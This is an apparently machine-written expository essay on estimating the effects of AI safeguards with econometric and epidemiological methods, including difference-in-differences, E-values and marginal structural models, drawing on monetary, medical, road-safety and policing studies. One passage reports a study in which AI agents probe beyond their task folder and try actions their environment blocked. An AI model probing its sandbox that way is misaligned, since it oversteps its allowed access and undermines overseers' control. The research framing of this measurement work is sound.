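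Romer and Romer (2004), in *A New Measure of Monetary Shocks*, applied this idea to the Federal Reserve, the institution that inspired Friedman's thermostat. The Fed tends to cut interest rates when it expects a recession, so a simple regression understates the power of its policy. But before each meeting of the Fed's policy committee, its staff forecast output, inflation and unemployment. The Fed releases these forecasts years later, so researchers can see what information the committee had when it set rates.

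Romer and Romer used minutes, transcripts and internal memos to work out how much the committee intended to change its main interest rate at each meeting from 1969 to 1996. They then regressed those changes on the staff forecasts, which accounted for 28% of the variation, and used the remaining variation to estimate the effects of policy. They attributed this remainder to causes such as changing beliefs about how inflation works, concern about the exchange rate, politics, and the moods and persuasiveness of the people in the room.

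The adjustment changed the results a great deal. After a rise of one percentage point in the adjusted series, industrial production fell, and it was down 4.3% after about two years. Prices hardly moved for 22 months, but after 48 months they were 6% lower than they would otherwise have been. With the actual interest rate instead, the effect on production was weaker and slower, and prices were higher in all 48 months, so raising interest rates seemed to cause inflation, much as a safeguard can seem to cause harm.

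The method assumes that the committee had no useful information beyond the forecasts. Romer and Romer checked this for 35 meetings with records of the members' own forecasts, and found that they differed from the staff's by only about a quarter of a percentage point for growth and inflation. They also left out rate changes made between meetings, because no forecast showed what had prompted them. Cochrane (2004), in *Comments on “A new measure of monetary shocks”*, found strong historical evidence that the forecasts were important. He described them as sufficient statistics, meaning that they contain everything relevant that the Fed knew. Aruoba and Drechsel later extended the method to include the text of the staff documents, since a forecast of 2% growth can come with a confident or a worried explanation.

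AI developers have similar records:

| Decision | Record of what the controller knew | Possible source of independent variation |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for a new model | Test results before deployment | A launch deadline, or an unusually cautious review team |
| Safeguards for a product | Internal risk rating and launch memo | A customer's contract |
| Blocking a request | Classifier score | A change of threshold to save computing costs |
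| Restricting an account | The user's earlier flagged requests | Which reviewer handled the case |

The records have to date from the time of the decision, since a risk rating revised after an incident already reflects the outcome. They also have to describe the risk before the new safeguard. The Fed's forecasts are useful because the staff almost always assumed that policy would stay the same in the short run. A rating of "low risk after mitigation" would be much less useful, because it mixes R with the developer's guess about b.

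A test doesn't have to predict harm well to be useful for this adjustment. Jiang and Colditz (2026) warn in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* that performance on tests before deployment may not predict behaviour in routine use, which is a serious weakness in a test meant to protect the public. But if a developer chose its safeguards by a poor test and nothing else, adjusting for the test score still removes the bias created by that choice.

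Most of these records are private. To estimate how automation affects harm, *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) argues for working with deploying organisations to get internal audit data instead of relying on public incident databases. It also calls for test results with known error rates and logs of failures that someone caught in time. It estimates that a study would need more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with little automation, to reliably detect a threefold difference in harm. Few AI developers could supply that many for a single safeguard. The small number of decisions is a further limit, since a developer might launch only a handful of major models a year, while the Fed's committee met well over 200 times in the years that Romer and Romer studied.

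### When past safeguards change later risk

The methods so far assume that safeguards don't affect the underlying risk, but over time they often do. If a strong filter drives attackers to other products this month, next month's risk will be lower, and the developer may relax the filter in response. Next month's risk is then partly a result of the earlier safeguard, and it also influences the choice of the next one.

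An example of a company with 2,000 products shows why ordinary adjustment fails. In May, the company puts monitors on 1,000 of them at random. Many attackers move away from monitored products, so by June only 400 of those 1,000 are high-risk, compared with 800 of the other 1,000. In June, the company monitors 75% of all high-risk products and 25% of all low-risk ones. Without a monitor that month, a high-risk product has 100 incidents per million sessions and a low-risk one has 20. A monitor lowers either rate by 10.

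| Monitored in | High-risk in June | Low-risk in June | Average incidents in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both months | 300 products, 90 incidents each | 150 products, 10 incidents each | 63 |
| Neither month | 200 products, 100 incidents each | 150 products, 20 incidents each | 66 |

The average would have been 42 incidents per million sessions if the company had monitored every product in both months, and 84 if it had monitored none. Two months of monitoring therefore prevent 42 incidents, but the simple comparison shows a difference of only about 2 because the company assigned June's monitors to the risky products. Comparing products with the same June risk gives a difference of 10, which is the effect of June's monitor alone. Holding June's risk constant leaves out the benefit of May's monitor, which had already lowered that risk by driving attackers away.

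Adjusting for June's risk can also create new bias. A product that is still high-risk after a month of monitoring probably has another problem. If the analyst has no record of that problem, comparing the product with an unmonitored high-risk one will make May's monitor look less effective than it was.

A marginal structural model avoids both errors by weighting instead of holding June's risk constant. Each product counts in inverse proportion to its chance of getting the safeguards it actually got, given its history up to then. In the first row of the table, the 300 high-risk products had a 75% chance of a June monitor and count as 400. The 150 low-risk products had a 25% chance and count as 600. Those are the numbers of high-risk and low-risk products that May's monitoring produced, and their average is 42. The same calculation for the second row gives 84. (May's monitors were random, so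 they don't affect the weights here. If the company had chosen them by risk too, the analyst would multiply the chances for the two months.)

Hernán, Brumback and Robins (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine*, applied the method to the HIV drug zidovudine, which doctors prescribed depending on patients' CD4 counts. They followed 2,178 HIV-positive men in four US metropolitan areas, none of whom had an AIDS-defining illness or was taking antiretroviral drugs at the start. Over a median of 69 months, 1,296 of the men began zidovudine and 750 died. The table gives the death rate for men on the drug divided by the rate for men not on it.

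| Analysis | Ratio of death rates | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 3.6 | 3.0–4.3 |
| Adjusted for health at the start | 2.3 | 1.9–2.8 |
| Adjusted for health at the start and for changes since | 0.4 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Weighted (marginal structural model) | 0.7 | 0.6–1.0 |

In the first two estimates, zidovudine appears to raise the death rate. Men started the drug when their CD4 counts fell, so adjusting for their health at the start of follow-up removed only some of the bias. The estimate of 0.4 looks most favourable to the drug, but Hernán and colleagues say it has no causal interpretation, because the later measurements were partly results of earlier treatment. The weighted estimate implies that zidovudine reduced the death rate by about 30%.

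That estimate depends on strong assumptions. The records have to include, for every month, everything that influenced both treatment and survival, and the model that predicts treatment has to be correct. Weights can also become extreme. After two years, one man's estimated chance of having his own treatment history was 0.002, so under the simplest weighting scheme he would have counted as 500 people. Hernán and colleagues used "stabilised" weights, which take each man's chance of having his treatment history given only his past treatment and initial health, and divide it by that chance given his later measurements as well. At two years, the stabilised weights ranged from 0.14 to 6.67.

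Hernán and colleagues warn against weighting when everyone at some level of risk is certain to get the same treatment, because no weight can make up for a group with nobody in it. Weighting therefore can't be used to evaluate many capability thresholds, since a company that protects every model above a threshold has no unprotected ones there to count more heavily. An older method, g-estimation of structural nested models, can still work with such data if the treatment varied at other levels of risk. It is also better for evaluating rules that respond to events, such as "tighten the filter whenever incidents rise", which is how many developers behave.

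### Inspections and AI agents

Two recent studies show how much adjusting for risk depends on what researchers can measure. In *Building Safer Sites*, Ou, Li and colleagues (2025) linked American records of construction accidents and safety inspections from 2013 to 2022. Some inspections follow a safety complaint, so this safeguard goes to sites where somebody has seen danger. The researchers compared these inspections with those that had other causes, and checked whether each site had an accident in the next 90 days.

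It matched the two groups on a propensity score, the estimated probability that an inspection was complaint-driven given the employer's size, industry, region and past violations. After matching, accidents were 17.3% less likely following complaint-driven inspections. Ou and colleagues conclude that inspections initiated by workers help prevent accidents.

The evidence for the 17.3% benefit is weak. The study reports no confidence interval and no check that the matched groups were alike. The matching score also can't include the hazard that led the worker to complain. If complaints come from unusually dangerous sites, the true benefit is larger than 17.3%. But the comparison sites were also inspected, and if many of those inspections followed accidents, the comparison sites may have been more dangerous. Choosing sites for inspection at random would remove this uncertainty.

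Jiang and Colditz had far more control over their data. They followed 200 AI agents, built on nine language models, like participants in a long-term health study. Each agent worked through the same 18 data-analysis tasks. The researchers recorded "curiosity" (opening a file in the task folder that the task didn't need) and "probing" (going beyond the folder, for instance by searching the system or trying something the environment blocked).

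Agents were curious in 23% of the 3,600 tasks and probed in 18%. After adjusting for the model, the task and how many commands the agent had already run, the odds of probing were 1.96 times as high when the agent had been curious earlier in the task (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55). If curiosity causes probing, preventing curiosity would avoid about a quarter of the probing.

Giving every agent the same tasks removes a major source of confounding, because no developer was sending the riskiest work to particular agents. Counting only curiosity that came before the probing rules out reverse causation within a task. However, an agent that happens to start a task planning to explore everything may show both curiosity and probing, and none of the measured variables would capture that plan. Limiting which files such an agent can open might not reduce its probing. Jiang and Colditz acknowledge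 that they can't exclude unmeasured confounding.

Their second study is closer to a test of a safeguard. It followed 106 agents through 20 tasks each and recorded whether they examined the data before choosing how to analyse it. Agents that had checked more often on earlier tasks were less likely to get the next one wrong (odds ratio 0.82 per standard deviation of checking). Using earlier tasks helps because an agent might check most carefully when the current task looks difficult. Difficult tasks also tend to produce more errors, which would make checking look useless even if it helped.

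### How strong a hidden risk would have to be

No analyst can prove that the adjustment included everything relevant, but it is possible to calculate how much an omission would have to matter. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, describe a hidden factor by two ratios. One is how far the factor multiplies the risk of the outcome, and the other is how much more common it is in one group than in the other. If these are p and q, the factor can change the observed risk ratio by at most

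pq / (p + q − 1)

The E-value is the smallest value that p and q would both need in order to explain away the whole association. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1,

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a ratio below 1, the analyst first takes its inverse. The construction study's 17.3% reduction is a ratio of 0.827, whose inverse is 1.21, so the E-value is 1.21 + √(1.21 × 0.21), or about 1.7. A hidden factor that made accidents 1.7 times as likely and was 1.7 times as common at the comparison sites could explain the entire result, and a recent accident could easily be such a factor.

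In the study of curious agents, the outcome is common, so VanderWeele and Ding's approximation first takes the square root of the odds ratio. That turns 1.96 into 1.4 and gives an E-value of about 2.15. For the lower end of the confidence interval, the E-value is only 1.24. If a tendency to explore doubled the risk of probing and were three times as common among the curious agents, it could change the risk ratio by a factor of up to 2 × 3/(2 + 3 − 1) = 1.5, more than enough to explain the association.

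Srivastava and Sah propose using the E-value for AI incident data. The E-value addresses only confounding, not the bias that arises when a monitor raises the number of recorded incidents or a database collects mainly dramatic cases. VanderWeele and Ding set no threshold for a good E-value, but they note that factors with twofold or threefold effects are not particularly common in medicine and social science, and that factors related that strongly to both treatment and outcome are even rarer.

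Such factors may be much more common where a controller is at work. The zidovudine estimate of 2.3 already allowed for the men's health at the start, but changes in their health after that were enough to reverse the result. This happened even though the estimate's E-value is about 3 by VanderWeele and Ding's formula for common outcomes, which would look fairly reassuring. CD4 counts guided treatment and also strongly predicted death. In the weighted analysis, men who began with a count below 200 died at nearly seven times the rate of those who began at 500 or more.

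When evaluating safeguards, it is often more important to know how much hidden risk it would take to conceal a benefit. *Examples from Sensitivity Analysis without Assumptions*, a guide on CRAN, the main software archive for the statistical language R, shows how to calculate an E-value for a true effect other than zero. The analyst divides the observed ratio by the supposed true one and puts the result into the same formula. Suppose that, after adjustment, protected products still have 1.2 times as many incidents as unprotected ones, but the developer maintains that its safeguard halves them. The ratio to explain is 1.2/0.5 = 2.4, and the E-value is about 4.2.

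A hidden factor that strong would be implausible in most medical studies, but it can be ordinary when a classifier decides which requests to protect. In the earlier classifier example, the flagged requests had 200 times the underlying risk of the others.

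## First differences: comparing changes instead of levels

Adjusting for risk works only if somebody has measured the risk. Without a measurement, an analyst can sometimes make the risk cancel out by comparing each deployment with itself at an earlier date. Subtracting the equation Y = R − bS for one period from the same equation for the next gives

ΔY = ΔR − bΔS

where Δ marks a first difference, the change in a quantity from one period to the next. Any part of the underlying risk that stays constant within a deployment disappears. The companion app's underlying risk is higher than the writing assistant's by 80 incidents per million sessions, because its users are more vulnerable. If they are equally vulnerable in both periods, that gap drops out of ΔR, and the analyst doesn't need to know its size.

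The slope of a regression of ΔY on ΔS has the same form as the slope in levels:

slope = Cov(ΔS, ΔR) / Var(ΔS) − b

The first-difference estimate equals −b only if changes in the safeguard are unrelated to changes in the risk. A developer can protect its riskiest products most heavily and still meet this condition, as long as it doesn't also adjust its safeguards in response to changes in the risk.

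Differencing helps most when risk varies widely across products but changes little within each product. Suppose underlying risk has a standard deviation of 40 across a company's products, while the quarterly change in a product's risk has a standard deviation of only 4. The company sets safeguard strength by the forecast rule with k = 0.0625, and b is 10, as before. It also adds independent variation to safeguard strength, drawn afresh each quarter with a standard deviation of 0.7 units. A regression in levels then gives a slope of +4.8, and one in first differences gives −9.0, close to the true −10. Without the independent variation, both would give +6, because the company would change its safeguards by the same rule it used to set them.

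### One more unit for the companion app

Suppose the company raises the companion app from 6 units of safeguard to 7 and leaves the writing assistant at 1. The effect an analyst sees depends on why the company made the change.

| Companion app's underlying risk | Incidents before | Incidents after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| Rises from 100 to 115 and stays there | 40 | 45 | +5 |
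| Is 120 during a one-off spike, then returns to 100 | 60 | 30 | −30 |

The extra unit prevents 10 incidents per million sessions in every row, but the observed change matches that effect only in the first. In the second row, the company was responding to a lasting rise in risk. Incidents would have reached 55 without the extra unit, but the analyst sees only that the company tightened the safeguard and incidents rose. This is the thermostat effect in changes instead of levels. In the third row, the company responded to a spike that was about to end. Incidents would have fallen by 20 even if it had done nothing, and the comparison wrongly attributes that drop to the safeguard as well.

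These biases run in opposite directions even though the company tightened the safeguard for the same reason both times. When it makes the decision, it often can't know whether the rise will last.

### Difference-in-differences

Risk can also change everywhere at once. Suppose a new jailbreak adds 15 to the underlying risk of both products just as the companion app gets its extra unit. The companion app's incidents rise from 40 to 45 and the writing assistant's from 10 to 25. Subtracting the writing assistant's change from the companion app's gives 5 − 15 = −10, which is the true effect. This method is called difference-in-differences. With subscripts for the two products,

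ΔY₁ − ΔY₂ = (ΔR₁ − ΔR₂) − b(ΔS₁ − ΔS₂)

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both products' incidents would have changed by the same amount if the company had left its safeguards alone. The products can start from very different levels. But if the jailbreak worked only on the companion app, and the company tightened the safeguard for that reason, the trends are not parallel and the answer is +5.

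The result can also depend on whether changes are measured in counts or percentages. Suppose the jailbreak raises each product's underlying risk by 15%, to 115 and 23. Incidents rise by 5 in the companion app and by 3 in the writing assistant, so the safeguard seems to add 2 incidents. But those increases are 12.5% and 30%, so in percentage terms the safeguard seems to help. An analyst with no reason to prefer one scale should report both.

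With more products and periods, analysts usually run a regression with fixed effects. It gives each product its own constant, which accounts for permanent differences in risk, and each period its own constant, which accounts for changes common to all products. For two products and two periods, the regression is the same calculation as difference-in-differences.

### The dip before job training

*The Early History of Program Evaluation and the Department of Labor* (Ashenfelter, 2014) traces difference-in-differences to an American job-training programme of the early 1970s. Orley Ashenfelter, an economist, ran a government office that had to find out whether the programme raised trainees' incomes. The office linked training records to Social Security earnings records and compared the trainees with a random sample of workers. Trainees earned less than other workers both before and after the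 programme, so comparing levels would have made training look harmful. The office therefore compared how much each group's earnings grew. Ashenfelter liked the method partly because officials could understand it without a long explanation.

Comparing changes in earnings soon ran into trouble because trainees' earnings had dropped sharply just before they enrolled, a pattern now known as Ashenfelter's dip. People often look for training after something has gone wrong at work, and some of them would have recovered without it. The gains looked large when measured from the bottom of the dip, but quite different when measured from an earlier year. Ashenfelter concluded that only random assignment could settle how much the training had raised earnings.

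Later studies could check the method against randomised trials. *Covariates diff in diff and Lalonde* and *When do covariates rescue a difference-in-differences?* both discuss a training programme that raised earnings by $1,794 according to its trial. When *When do covariates rescue a difference-in-differences?* replaces the trial's control group with a survey of ordinary Americans, difference-in-differences gives $3,621, about twice the true effect. Adding personal characteristics to the regression as simple controls doesn't help, because they are constant over time and the method already removes fixed differences between people. *Covariates diff in diff and Lalonde* allows earnings trends to vary with characteristics such as schooling and gets $1,711, close to the trial's result. Without the trial, though, nobody would have known which of the two estimates was more accurate.

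Knowing why people enrolled also helps. Heckman and Smith (1999), in *The Pre-Program Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation*, used a large experiment to find out what participants would have earned without training. Changes in whether people were working, looking for work or neither predicted enrolment better than changes in their earnings did. Comparing people with similar chances of enrolling then removed much of the bias. An AI developer could similarly find out what prompts its staff to tighten a safeguard. If they respond to press coverage, comparing products with similar incident histories may not be enough.

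### Speed cameras at accident sites

Regression to the mean is the tendency of an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. It can happen even if the underlying risk never changes. Suppose a company has 200 products that each average four incidents a month, and it tightens the safeguards on any product that has eight or more. If incidents occur independently, about ten products will reach eight in a given month by chance, with an average of 8.7 incidents. The next month, those products will average four again. A safeguard that does nothing will therefore seem to have cut incidents by more than half.

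British speed cameras are a well-studied case. Slides from the International Transport Forum list the government's criteria for installing them between 2000 and 2007, which included four collisions causing death or serious injury per kilometre in three years. Some roads that met this criterion were consistently dangerous, while others had unusually many collisions in those three years by chance.

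Maher (2013), in *Statistical Advice*, a report for Scotland's camera programme, describes an earlier attempt to separate the causes of a 54% fall in fatal and serious collisions at camera sites. Of the 54 percentage points, 10 were attributed to the general trend towards safer roads, 34 to regression to the mean and 10 to the cameras. Without cameras, 56 of every 100 collisions would have remained, and the cameras prevented 10 of those, or about 18%. An analyst who allowed only for the trend would have estimated the cameras' effect at about 49%.

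The usual correction is the Empirical Bayes method, which replaces the count before treatment with a weighted average of that count and the number expected at similar sites. In one of Maher's examples, a rural road had 8 injury collisions in the three years before it got a camera, while a model based on traffic and road length predicted 6.12. The model gets a weight of only 0.24 because it is not very precise, so the corrected count is 0.24 × 6.12 + 0.76 × 8 = 7.55. After allowing for the trend and a longer follow-up period, the expected number without the camera is 16.5, and the road had 10, a reduction of 39.5%. Using the original 8 would have given a reduction of about 43%.

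This correction depends on choosing the right "similar sites". In a 2010 review for the RAC Foundation, a British motoring charity, Richard Allsop argued that the usual choice was probably wrong. Engineers and police officers had picked the camera sites partly for their history of speeding and speed-related collisions, so even in an average year those sites were probably more dangerous than other roads with the same traffic. If so, the method overcorrects and makes cameras look less effective than they are. The same overcorrection could happen with AI products if a company's safety staff had good reasons, beyond the incident count, for singling some out.

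Allsop also found more direct evidence of regression to the mean. Four areas supplied figures for the three years before the "before" period, when their camera sites had 757 serious cases. The national trend should have reduced that to about 681 in the "before" period, but the sites had 910, so the starting point seems to have been about a third too high. That estimate of the error is too large if some of the roads had become permanently more dangerous, because only the temporary part of the excess is regression to the mean.

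The size of the correction varies widely from place to place. York and North Yorkshire Road Safety Partnership's *Road Safety Enforcement Reviews* (2025) includes a Newcastle University study summarising several evaluations of mobile cameras. At 22 sites in North Yorkshire, a 28% fall in casualties shrank to 20% after researchers allowed for the trend and regression to the mean. At 56 sites in the Northumbria police area, a 32% fall shrank to 7%. After the same corrections, the university's newest estimate for York and North Yorkshire is a 36% reduction, based on five years of data on each side of the change.

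Speed cameras seem to prevent collisions, though fewer than the raw figures suggest. RAC Foundation's *Speed camera data* (2019) reports that, after both corrections, injury collisions near 551 cameras fell by an average of 14%. The systematic review *Effectiveness of speed cameras in preventing road traffic collisions and related casualties* found that studies consistently favoured cameras, but that most lacked satisfactory comparison groups.

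### Police and crime

Research on police numbers has mostly risked understating the benefit of more police, whereas the main danger with speed cameras was exaggerating their benefit. *Using Electoral Cycles in Police Hiring to Estimate the Effect of Police on Crime* (Levitt, 1997) cites a survey of 22 studies that compared cities, 18 of which found either no relation between police and crime or more crime where there were more police. Detroit, for example, had twice as many officers per resident as Omaha and more than four times the rate of violent crime.

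Levitt studied data on 59 large American cities from 1970 to 1992. The results below are elasticities, the percentage change in violent crime that goes with 1% more police.

| Method | Levitt's estimate | McCrary's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | +0.28 | Not given |
| First differences | −0.27 | −0.12 |
| First differences, using elections | −1.39 | −0.79 |

Differencing reversed the sign because it removed the lasting differences between cities such as Detroit and Omaha. But cities may also hire more police when they expect crime to rise, which would hide part of the effect even in first differences, as in the second row of the companion app's table. Levitt therefore looked for changes in hiring that had nothing to do with crime. Police forces grew by about 2% in years with an election for mayor or governor and not at all in other years. If, after controlling for factors such as welfare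 spending and unemployment, elections affect crime only through police numbers, the extra hiring in election years is independent variation, and elections can serve as what economists call an instrument. Using this instrument, Levitt estimated an effect five times as large as the one from ordinary first differences.

That result depended on a programming error. *Are Big Cities More Dangerous?* (McCrary 2019), a set of papers for a law and economics seminar, includes a 2002 comment on Levitt's study. Levitt had combined several types of crime and meant to give less weight to those that fluctuate most, such as murder, but his code gave them more. With the correct weights, the election-based estimate fell to −0.79 (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 0.4) and was no longer distinguishable from zero or from the ordinary estimate. Elections explained only about 2% of the variation in the growth of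 police forces, too little to measure the effect of police on crime. McCrary concluded only that this method couldn't detect an effect, not that police have none.

*Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?* (2018), by Chalfin and McCrary, identifies inaccurate police counts as another reason why first differences had shown such small effects. The FBI and the Census Bureau each collect counts of police officers in American cities. Across 242 cities from 1960 to 2010, the two counts agreed almost perfectly in levels, with a slope of 0.99 when the log of one was regressed on the log of the other. For annual growth rates, the slope was only 0.22. The FBI's figures showed New York losing about a quarter of its officers in 2003 and hiring most of them back the next year, but the police department's own records showed no such drop.

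Errors like these matter little in levels, because cities differ greatly in size. Differencing removes most of the real variation and keeps the errors. If the errors are random, they shrink the estimated effect by the factor

variance of true changes / (variance of true changes + variance of errors in the changes)

The same would happen with AI safeguards. Suppose their true strength has a standard deviation of 3 units across products, and the analyst measures it each quarter with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.5. About 97% of the variation in measured strength is then real. But if a typical product's strength changes by only half a unit per quarter, only a third of the variation in measured changes is real, and a true effect of −10 would be estimated as about −3.3. Adding control variables can make this worse, because they explain some of the real changes but none of the errors.

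Chalfin and McCrary corrected the problem by using each count as an instrument for the other, which works if the errors in the two counts are unrelated. For murder, ordinary first differences gave elasticities of −0.20 with the FBI's count and −0.14 with the Census Bureau's. The corrected estimate was −0.67, with a margin of error of 0.47. They concluded that earlier estimates of this kind were generally too small by a factor of four to five.

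This correction doesn't remove the bias that arises when cities hire police because they expect more crime. Chalfin and McCrary argue that any such bias would make their estimates understate how much police reduce crime, and their results barely changed when they controlled for local economies, population and the spread of crack cocaine. Measurement error is therefore probably a large part of why police had seemed so ineffective, although controls can't rule out hiring in response to something the researchers didn't measure. Other economists have avoided that problem by studying sudden police deployments after terrorist attacks.

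An AI developer could apply the same correction if it had two separate measures of a safeguard's strength, such as an automated test and an outside red team's success rate. The errors in the two measures would have to be unrelated, so two tests built from the same list of attacks would not work.

### Delayed effects and slower growth

First differences can also miss a real effect that takes time to appear. Levitt expects such a delay with police because criminals may need time to notice that they are more likely to get caught, and because an arrest today can prevent crimes for as long as the offender is in prison. He therefore added together the effects of this year's and last year's changes in police numbers. The benefit of banning an abusive account likewise continues for as long as the person stays away.

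Suppose a unit of safeguard prevents 4 incidents per million sessions in its first month and 10 in every later month. An analyst who compares the month before the change with the month after it will find an effect of 4. Including the previous month's change in the regression reveals the other 6:

ΔY = ΔR − 4ΔS − 6ΔS (previous month)

Some safeguards slow the growth of harm without lowering its current level. Jailbreaks that users share online are an example, because a safeguard that makes new ones harder to find does nothing about those already in circulation. Suppose incidents would grow by 12 a month without safeguards and each unit of strength slows that growth by 2. At 3 units, incidents grow by 6 a month. If the company moves to 5 units, they grow by 2 a month. Incidents are still higher after the change than before it, so a simple before-and-after comparison makes the safeguard look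 harmful. The analyst should compare the growth in incidents with the level of S, because here

ΔY = 12 − 2S

*Three more stories about causation* illustrates how hard such an effect can be to spot. Bob's exercise follows a cosine wave and his health a sine wave, so over a full cycle the correlation between them is zero. Yet exercise could be determining how fast his health improves, or affecting his health after a delay of a quarter of a cycle. Taking first differences of both doesn't help, because the changes are also waves a quarter of a cycle apart, so their correlation is zero too.

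The same waves can also make it hard to tell whether the safeguard is affecting incidents or incidents are affecting the safeguard. If incidents peak a quarter of a cycle before the safeguard does, the safeguard may be slowing the growth of harm. But a useless safeguard would show the same pattern if the risk happened to rise and fall in a regular cycle and the developer kept tightening the safeguard while incidents were above target. Real records are less regular, so they usually contain more clues about what came first.

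### Checks on a before-and-after comparison

An analyst should first check how incidents were trending before the safeguards changed. If the trend was already different in products that later got stronger safeguards, the parallel trends assumption is hard to defend. One test is to regress earlier changes in incidents on later changes in safeguards. A safeguard can't affect the past, so a clear relation suggests the company was responding to incidents or to something connected with them.

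Passing this test is reassuring but not conclusive. With few incidents, the groups could have been drifting apart undetected. A company that acts on a forecast can also pass the test and still violate parallel trends. If it tightens safeguards just before an expected wave of attacks, the earlier record will be flat, but risk will rise just as the new safeguards arrive.

Using several earlier periods helps with regression to the mean. The next table shows the companion app over three months in each of the three earlier cases, with the extra unit arriving at the start of the third month.

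| Underlying risk | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Change from month 2 | Change from month 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 40 | 40 | 30 | −10 | −10 |
| Lasting rise of 15 | 40 | 55 | 45 | −10 | +5 |
| One-off spike of 20 | 40 | 60 | 30 | −30 | −10 |

Month 2 is the right starting point if the rise in risk lasted, and month 1 is right if it was a spike. If only part of the rise lasted, the true effect lies between the two estimates. The analyst can report both as a range, provided that risk didn't climb further in month 3 or fall below where it started. The range may be too wide to be useful. For example, the incidents in the second row are consistent with a lasting rise and a safeguard that prevents 10 incidents, or with a spike and a safeguard that causes 5. Testing whether the jailbreak behind the rise still works on an unprotected copy of the model could show whether the rise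 lasted.

Road safety researchers have used extra periods similarly. Maher cites a study of 906 sites where at least six months passed between the decision to treat a site and the treatment. After treatment, collisions were 43% lower than in the period that prompted the decision, but only 23% lower than in the waiting period, which had played no part in the choice of sites. TransportXtra's *DfT endorses new method to measure speed camera impacts* reports that the British transport department's head of statistics backed a version of this approach that divides the record into four periods. An AI developer could do the same by logging both the date of each decision to tighten a safeguard and the date the change took effect.

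Finally, the analyst can vary the gap between the periods being compared. Real changes in safeguard strength often build up over a longer gap while random measurement errors don't, so the errors distort the estimate less. In the earlier example of inaccurately measured safeguards, a true effect of −10 was estimated as −3.3 over one quarter. If each quarter's changes are independent, the estimate would be −6.7 over four quarters and −8.0 over eight. An estimated effect that grows with the gap suggests either measurement error or a delayed benefit.

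Longer gaps also give the controller more time to respond to risk. Chalfin and McCrary used only annual changes for this reason, because over several years a city can adjust its police force in response to how lawless it seems. If an estimate shrinks or turns positive as the gap grows, the most likely reason is that the developer has been strengthening its safeguards wherever the risk was rising.

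## Designs based on the timing of a safeguard

First differences fail when a developer changes a safeguard because the risk is changing. But safeguards sometimes change at times unrelated to changes in the risk. For example, a law takes effect on a date that legislators fixed a year earlier, or a filter stops working because a supplier's server broke down. An analyst who knows the date of such a change can compare incidents just before and just after it.

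The analyst also has to measure incidents before the developer reacts. Suppose a supplier's breakdown removes one of the companion app's 6 units of safeguard, so incidents jump from 40 to 50 per million sessions. The developer then tightens other filters, which removes half of the remaining increase each week. Incidents over the first four weeks are 50, 45, 42.5 and 41.25. The first week shows the true effect, an increase of 10, but the four-week average shows an increase of only 4.7. After three months the rate is back to about 40, so a measurement taken then would show almost no effect from the breakdown.

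Short windows contain fewer incidents, though. With 1 million sessions a week, the app would have about 50 incidents in the first week. A count of that size typically varies by about 7 by chance, so a rise of 10 could easily be luck. With 10 million sessions, the rise would be 100 and the typical chance variation about 22. The method therefore works best for products with a lot of traffic and for harms that follow quickly from use.

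### Fast measurement and outside changes

A capacitor, an electronic component that stores charge, illustrates why speed matters. The current through it is proportional to the rate at which the voltage across it changes, so changes in the voltage completely determine the current. Kennaway simulated a randomly drifting voltage and plotted it against the current. The points traced visible curves when the readings were close together in time, but when the readings were so far apart that each voltage was unrelated to the one before, the points formed a shapeless cloud and no statistic could have detected the connection.

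Some work on causal inference recommends leaving enough time between readings for short-term effects to die down. Kennaway points out that with a control system, this discards the only useful evidence. Monthly incident totals can hide a safeguard's effect in the same way if the developer retunes the safeguard every few days.

But measuring quickly isn't enough. Kennaway repeated the simulations with disturbances that changed ten times as fast as the controller could respond. The correlations changed completely, but in the simplest system the controller's action was still uncorrelated with the outcome, because the action in that system is a running total of past errors. In two other systems, the action had no correlation with any other variable. At speeds in between, the correlations are a mix of the fast and slow patterns.

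An hourly incident log can therefore be as uninformative as a monthly one if the developer's own rule causes every change in the safeguard. Besides frequent data, the analyst needs a change that the rule did not cause. The developer will still try to offset the effects of that change, as it did with the supplier's breakdown.

### Interrupted time series and event studies

An interrupted time series uses only the record of the deployment that changed. The analyst fits a line to the incidents before the change, extends it past that date and measures how far later incidents depart from it. In one equation,

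incidents = starting level + trend × t + jump × A + change in trend × A × (t − t₀)

where t is time, t₀ is the date of the change, and A is 0 before that date and 1 from then on.

Suppose incidents have been rising by 2 a month and reach 40 in the last month before a new filter arrives. The old trend predicts 42 for the next month. If the app has 32 incidents that month, the filter's estimated effect is −10, whereas subtracting the previous month's count would give −8. The change-in-trend term captures the effect of safeguards that slow the growth of harm. In the earlier example, where two more units of strength slowed growth from 6 incidents a month to 2, that term would be −4.

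The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else happened on the same date. The first assumption is weak if a spike in incidents prompted the change, because incidents would tend to fall back towards their average anyway (regression to the mean). Ordinary standard errors are also usually too small, because neighbouring months resemble each other.

An event study compares deployments that added the safeguard with deployments that didn't, and estimates the difference between them separately for each period before and after the safeguard was introduced. If the safeguard caused a drop in incidents, the difference should stay level until the introduction date and then shift. *So You've Been Told to Do My Difference-in-Differences Thing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2019) recommends event studies over a single before-and-after estimate when an effect grows over time.

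Event studies can also show whether companies acted before a law took effect. If a law starts in January but most companies comply the previous November, the two groups will begin to diverge in November. An analyst who used December as the baseline would miss most of the effect, and should use October or earlier. But a fall in risk that began in November for some other reason would look much the same, so the analyst needs other evidence of when the companies acted, such as their release notes.

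### Narrow windows around announcements

*Identification in Macroeconomics* (Nakamura and Steinsson, 2017) describes how economists measure the change in market interest rates in a 30-minute window around an announcement by the Federal Reserve's policy committee. The Fed responds to the state of the economy, but prices before the announcement already reflect the response traders expect. Little else happens in half an hour, so the change mostly reflects the part of the decision that traders didn't expect. Real interest rates, which exclude expected inflation, moved about one-for-one with ordinary rates, even for several years ahead.

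This method gives much weaker evidence about economic output. The surprises are small, output responds over several quarters, and many other things affect the economy in the meantime. Someone studying AI safeguards would face the same limit. Hourly data could show how a new filter changes the number of harmful images a model generates, but probably not how many fewer people suffer from those images over the following year.

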